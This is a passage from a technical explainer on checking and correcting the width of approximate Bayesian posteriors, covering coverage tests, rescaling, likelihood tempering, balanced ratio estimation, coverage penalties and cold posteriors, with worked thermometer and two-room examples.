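| 74.10 | 66.84 | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.67 |

The method overshot its lowest KL target, reaching 133 nats instead of 80, but came within 1% of the two highest. If the codes matched the prior and every dimension carried the same amount of information, $\sigma$ would be about 0.21 at 11.56 kbps and about 0.00004 at 74.10 kbps.

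For sound effects, 11.56 kbps gave the best results on both measures. However, the KAD doesn't worsen steadily at higher bitrates, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, given a single generator per bitrate and 250 test prompts.

No bitrate is clearly best in the speech results. The word error rate is equally low at the lowest and highest bitrates, but Seetharaman and Kumar found that some of the high-bitrate speech sounded more monotonous and less natural. They suggest that the speech generator can copy information directly from the codes of the sample voice it imitates, which would make the effect of the bitrate harder to interpret.

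## Testing and correcting the width against known answers

Engineers who build image and audio generators can judge a posterior's width by the output of a second model. A statistician who reports an interval has no such output, and on real data the true value of the quantity being estimated is unknown. But the statistician can use their own model to simulate data sets with known true values, and then directly test coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value.

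### The coverage test

1. Draw a latent value $z$ from the prior.
2. Simulate an observation $x$ from the likelihood $p(x|z)$.
3. Fit $q$ to $x$ without using $z$.
4. Check whether the 90% interval of $q$ contains $z$.
5. Repeat many times and compare the share of successes with 90%.

The exact posterior passes this test. Each pair $(z, x)$ comes from the joint distribution, so among simulations that produce a given $x$, $z$ follows $p(z|x)$.

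Suppose a faulty method finds the correct mean in the thermometer example but reports a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Four simulated rounds might look like this.

| Actual temperature | Reading | Interval with σ = 0.25 | Interval with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.49 to 1.31 | 0.08 to 1.72 |
| −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.64 (miss) | −0.60 to 1.05 |
| 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.79 to 1.61 | 0.38 to 2.02 |
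| −1.10 | −0.60 | −0.86 to −0.04 (miss) | −1.27 to 0.37 |

Over many rounds, the narrow intervals contain the temperature 59% of the time. The standard error of a 90% coverage estimate is about three percentage points with 100 rounds and one with 1,000.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use a more detailed version called simulation-based calibration checking. In each round, they record the fraction of samples from $q$ that lie below the true value. Over many rounds, these fractions are uniform between 0 and 1 if $q$ is exact. They cluster near 0 and 1 if $q$ is too narrow, and near 0.5 if it is too wide.

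### A perfect score for the prior

If $q$ equals the prior whatever the thermometer reads, its 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and contains the temperature 90% of the time. A VAE whose posterior has collapsed can pass a coverage test in the same way.

Averaging can also hide errors. Intervals that contain the true value 80% of the time for half of the inputs and 100% of the time for the other half have the same average coverage as intervals that contain it 90% of the time for every input.

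A coverage test therefore needs to be paired with a measure that accounts for sharpness, such as the length of the intervals or the average of $\log q(z|x)$ at the true $z$. Apart from a constant, this average is minus the forward KL, so only the exact posterior maximizes it.

| Posterior for the thermometer | Coverage of a 90% interval | Interval length | Average log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 1.64 | −0.73 |
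| Correct mean, σ = 0.25 | 59% | 0.82 | −1.53 |
| Correct mean, σ = 1 | 99.9% | 3.29 | −1.04 |
| Prior | 90% | 3.29 | −1.42 |

The prior's log density is 0.69 nats below the maximum, and this gap equals the information that a reading carries about the temperature. The overconfident posterior's log density is even lower.

*Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of check. It used the forward KL on simulated pairs to train a network that infers the position, brightness and shape of stars and galaxies from telescope images. Because a $q$ equal to the prior would have perfect coverage, it also plotted individual intervals against the true values to see whether they were narrow and followed the truth.

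The 90% intervals covered about 94% of the true positions and between 90% and 94% of the brightnesses. For the two numbers that describe a galaxy's elongation, coverage was only 74% and 77%. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, 74% would mean the reported standard deviation was about a third too small.

Duan and colleagues attribute the slightly wide intervals to the forward KL, but that can't explain the overconfidence about elongation. In a sample of brighter, well-separated galaxies, the elongation intervals covered 82% and 84%, so the overconfidence is probably worse for faint or overlapping galaxies.

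Even small errors can matter in astronomy because they can add up when researchers combine many galaxies to estimate a property of the population. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so coverage on real images could be worse if the simulator is inaccurate.

### Rescaling samples around their mean

If a coverage test shows that $q$ is too narrow, the simplest correction is to stretch it. Cai and colleagues replace each posterior sample $z$ with

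$$z' = \mu + k(z - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $q$. They choose a single factor $k$ from the simulations and then apply it to the posterior for the real data.

One way to choose $k$ is to try many values until the intervals reach the desired coverage. A quicker way is to compute a z-score for each simulation by subtracting the mean of $q$ from the true value and dividing the result by the standard deviation of $q$. The standard deviation of these z-scores is $k$. For the faulty thermometer method, $k$ is 2, which restores the exact posterior.

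In one test, Cai and colleagues made an exact posterior three times too narrow. The search gave factors between 2.98 and 3.17 for intervals of different probabilities, and the z-scores gave 3.08. They then fitted the eight-schools model with an automatic variational method. For the average effect across schools, using 1,000 simulated data sets, the search gave factors between 2.41 and 2.56, and the z-scores gave 2.48.

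With the z-score factor, the nominal 95%, 90%, 80% and 50% intervals had coverage of 95.8%, 90.9%, 78.8% and 50.5%, respectively. The search gave similar results, except that the paper lists 98.7% coverage for the 90% interval. That must be a misprint, because the wider 95% interval, with the same factor, had coverage of only 94.9%.

Stretching the variational posterior by a factor of 2.5 gave correct coverage but made it about 25% wider than the exact posterior. Long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs gave posteriors about twice as wide as the variational ones, so a factor of 2 would have corrected the width. The extra stretch compensates for errors in the mean, which varied between data sets. A factor of 2.5 implies a typical error in the mean of 1.5 fitted standard deviations, since $2^2 + 1.5^2 = 2.5^2$.

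The method requires many extra fits, although they can run in parallel and the factor can be reused for other data sets from the same model. A broad prior causes a more serious problem, because the factor is an average over all the values the prior allows, including those the real data have already ruled out.

Cai and colleagues show that the correction fails, even when $q$ is exact, if the simulated values are drawn from the fitted posterior instead. For the thermometer reading of 1.33, the correct posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, but their formulas change these to 1.25 and 0.45. The simulated temperatures average 1, but the prior pulls the estimates from their readings down to an average of 0.75. The procedure treats this gap as a bias and corrects it, although the gap comes from using the prior properly.

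This variant may still work approximately for a model with many similar groups, such as hundreds of schools instead of eight. Once the data determine how the groups vary, posterior draws for all the groups look much like draws from the prior.

### Giving the data less weight

Liu and Li (2025), in *Bend to Mend*, widen the posterior by refitting it with a weaker likelihood. Their target is

$$p_\omega(\theta|x) \propto p(\theta)\,p(x|\theta)^\omega, \qquad 0 < \omega \le 1,$$

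where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. With a large data set, the width grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt\omega$, so $\omega = 0.25$ doubles it. In a mixture model, where each data point has an unknown cluster label, $\omega$ also applies to the probabilities of the labels and to the entropy of $q$ over them. The formula for the label probabilities stays the same, but each cluster counts as if it had only $\omega$ times as many points.

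Liu and Li want intervals that contain a fixed true parameter in 95% of repeated data sets, whereas the earlier test averages over parameters from the prior. They choose $\omega$ using only the real data:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. For each candidate $\omega$, fit $q$ to one half and use its mean as a stand-in for the true value.
3. Resample the other half with replacement many times, and compute a 95% interval from each resample.
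4. Count how many intervals contain the stand-in.
5. Pick the $\omega$ for which this share is closest to 95%, and use it to fit the full data set.

The grid has 100 values of $\omega$ between 0.001 and 1. The program stores all the fits, so it can select a separate $\omega$ for each quantity of interest without refitting.

Under Liu and Li's theorem, the final interval's coverage tends to 95% as the data set and the number of resamples grow. The theorem assumes that the posterior mean converges to the true value for every $\omega$ considered, that the ends of the interval change smoothly with the data, that exactly one $\omega$ gives the right coverage, and that the likelihood meets certain technical conditions. In simulations of a two-cluster mixture and a mixture of regressions, with 500 repetitions each, they report coverage close to 95%, while ordinary variational intervals covered the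 true value too rarely.

A simple case casts doubt on the theorem. Suppose the unknown is the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, and $q$ is already exact, so the right choice is $\omega = 1$. Each interval's centre differs from the stand-in because of sampling error in the first half, sampling error in the second half, and the resampling. These three sources have equal variance, but the interval's width accounts for only one. With $\omega = 1$, an average of 74% of the intervals contain the stand-in. Raising this average to 95% requires $\omega = 1/3$, which makes the final interval 1.73 times too wide.

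More data would not help, because the disagreement between the halves shrinks at the same rate as the intervals. The good results in the simulations may depend on the algorithm drawing a new split for every $\omega$, since the choice of $\omega$ then depends partly on how closely the halves happen to agree.

A real example also suggests too much widening. Liu and Li analysed 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which form two distinct clusters. For the larger cluster's share of eruptions, the ordinary variational 95% interval was 0.584 to 0.698, and the corrected one was 0.538 to 0.726, which is 1.65 times as wide. If every eruption's cluster were known, the textbook interval for a proportion would be 0.114 wide, the same as the ordinary variational interval. Because the clusters are so distinct, uncertainty about the labels should add little to the width.

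The chosen $\omega$ varied widely between quantities. For the larger cluster's average eruption length it was 1, so the interval did not change. For the smaller cluster's average waiting time it was 0.127, and the interval widened from 53.5–55.9 minutes to 52.0–60.4. The interval's centre also moved by about a minute and a half, so a small $\omega$ can change the estimate as well as the width.

### Penalizing overconfidence during training

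In simulation-based inference, scientists have a program that simulates data but no formula for the likelihood. One popular method, neural ratio estimation, trains a classifier $d(z,x)$ to distinguish matched pairs, where $x$ came from $z$, from shuffled pairs, where the two are unrelated. The best possible classifier is

$$d^*(z,x) = \frac{p(z,x)}{p(z,x) + p(z)p(x)}, \qquad \frac{d^*}{1-d^*} = \frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)},$$

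so multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the exact posterior. A classifier trained on too few simulations can be overconfident.

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, add a penalty for violating a balancing condition,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[d] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[d] = 1.$$

The penalty is the squared difference between the two sides, multiplied by a weight, usually 100. The best classifier satisfies the condition, so the penalty doesn't change the ideal solution when simulations are unlimited.

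For example, let $z$ be the result of a fair coin toss and $x$ a sensor reading that is correct 90% of the time. The table gives the penalty for posteriors that assign different probabilities to the reading being correct.

| Probability assigned to the sensor being right | Left-hand side of the condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 90% (exact) | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.04 | 0.16 |
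| 50% (the prior) | 1 | 0 |

Neither the exact posterior nor the prior incurs the penalty. Like the coverage test, the penalty therefore cannot distinguish between them, so the classifier's ordinary loss has to encourage the use of $x$.

In general, the condition makes $(p(z,x) + p(z)p(x))\,d(z,x)$ a density that integrates to 1. The KL divergence from $p(z,x)$ to this density can't be negative, so

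$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\!\left[\log\frac{d^*}{d}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\!\left[\frac{d^*}{d}\right].$$

The average of $d^*/d$ over matched pairs is therefore at least 1, so a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the best one. This holds only on average, and the classifier can still be overconfident for particular observations.

Delaunoy and colleagues tested the penalty on problems from fields such as particle physics, epidemiology and astronomy, using 1,024 to 131,072 training simulations. Posteriors trained without the penalty were often overconfident, especially when simulations were scarce. With it, coverage averaged over five training runs was at or above the nominal level for every problem and number of simulations.

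This also lowered the log density at the true values, though by less as the number of simulations grew. On a particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, a weight of about 25 was enough to remove the overconfidence. At weights of about 1,000 or more, the posterior reverted to the prior.

*Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended the penalty to networks that output a posterior density directly. The penalty again helped on most problems, but every method stayed overconfident on the two-peaked Two Moons problem. Normalizing flows, which have to learn the prior that ratio estimation takes as given, had trouble satisfying the condition with few simulations. Starting them close to the prior reduced this difficulty.

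### Putting coverage into the loss

*Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) penalizes poor coverage directly. For each training pair, the method computes $a$, the share of $q$'s probability that lies where $q$'s density is lower than at the true $z$. If $q$ is exact, $a$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If $q$ is too narrow, the true $z$ often falls in its tails, so $a$ is often small.

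The program sorts the values of $a$ in a batch of $N$ pairs and compares the $i$-th smallest with $i/N$. The penalty is the average squared difference. In the main version, only values below $i/N$ add to the penalty, so the network isn't penalized for being underconfident. Counting and sorting don't have useful gradients, so training replaces them with smooth approximations.

This penalty, too, is satisfied when the posterior equals the prior, but on six test problems it generally reduced sharpness less than balancing did. With ratio estimation, it removed the overconfidence except on one problem with 1,024 simulations. The log density was usually higher than with balancing and close to that of the unpenalized method. With networks that output a density directly, coverage on a gravitational-wave problem stayed too low at every number of simulations tested. Falkiewicz and colleagues expect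 a larger penalty weight to fix this. A version that also penalized underconfidence worked on only some of the problems.

Training took about twice as long on a graphics processor. The program estimated each $a$ using only 16 draws from the prior, weighted by the density of $q$. If $q$ is concentrated in a region that holds 1% of the prior's probability, usually none of the 16 draws lands there. More draws improved coverage and log density in the tests, but problems with many parameters would need far more. Neither penalty has been shown to work on such problems.

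### When simulations are scarce

Delaunoy argues in the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2024) that scientists should prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. An overconfident posterior can lead them to reject a correct theory, whereas an underconfident one only keeps them from rejecting a wrong theory.

Penalties depend on averages over training simulations, so they are less reliable when simulations are few. The thesis therefore also tests Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks with different weights. Delaunoy designs the prior over the weights so that the untrained networks' average output is close to the prior over $z$. The posterior thus starts with nearly correct coverage and narrows as simulations are added.

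With only about ten simulations, these networks were at worst slightly overconfident, but they could need a few orders of magnitude more simulations than standard methods to reach the same log density. Delaunoy reduced the number needed by multiplying the KL between the fitted weights and their prior by 0.01, although with few simulations the posteriors then sometimes excluded plausible values.

That reduced weight was necessary in a cosmology problem, where 44,100 simulations had taken over 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. Delaunoy used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations, while the Bayesian network's posteriors were cautious and had a higher log density. With 200 test cases, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the small number of simulations limits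 the test as well as the training.

### One temperature for different directions

Another way to adjust a fitted posterior is to change its temperature. Odgers and colleagues raise the exact posterior to the power $1/T$ and fit a mean-field Gaussian to the result. In their linear regression, this leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every fitted variance by $T$, so a cold posterior ($T$ below 1) is narrower and a warm one is wider. The temperature of 0.01 in Delaunoy's networks is a different kind, because it weakens only the prior and so can move the mean.

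Cold posteriors often improve a neural network's predictions. Proposed explanations include data augmentation and a wrong likelihood or prior. Odgers and colleagues show that the effect can also occur with a correct model and no augmentation, because mean-field inference overestimates predictive variance on inputs similar to the training data, and cooling offsets this. But cooling also worsens the overconfidence in other directions.

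In the two-room example, matching the exact variance requires a temperature of $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.53$ for the difference between the rooms, which lowers the fitted variance, and $1.9/0.19 = 10$ for their common level, which raises it. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

| Temperature | Difference between rooms | Common level | One room's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 90% | 29% | 40% |
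| 1 | 98% | 40% | 53% |
| 5.26 | Almost 100% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 90% | 98% |

No single temperature gives correct coverage for more than one of these quantities. Stretching all the samples by one factor has the same limitation, because it also multiplies every variance by the same number.

### Different posteriors for different decisions

The mean-field posterior $q$ can understate or overstate a risk, depending on the decision. Suppose the best estimate for both rooms is the usual temperature, and a caretaker has to act if a particular room might be more than two degrees too cold. The exact probability is 2.3%, but $q$ gives about two in a million, so the caretaker would ignore a real risk. If the question is instead whether the rooms differ by more than one degree, the exact probability is 2.5% and $q$ gives 10%, so the caretaker would overestimate the risk.

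A separate correction for each quantity avoids this conflict. Cai and colleagues choose $k$ for one number at a time, and Liu and Li choose $\omega$ in the same way. If these corrections are accurate, they can recover the correlation that the mean-field family left out. For example, if each room's variance is 1 and the variance of their difference is 0.2, the covariance $c$ satisfies $2 - 2c = 0.2$, which gives the correct value of 0.9. But each estimate has its own error, and with many variables the resulting variances and covariances may not belong to any possible distribution.

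A VAE can also use different posteriors for training and for decisions. After training, the decoder is a fixed simulator with a known prior. A second encoder can then learn from simulated pairs using the forward KL, and a coverage test can check it without affecting the first encoder's codes. These checks apply only to data the decoder could have generated, so they can't show whether the model describes real images well.
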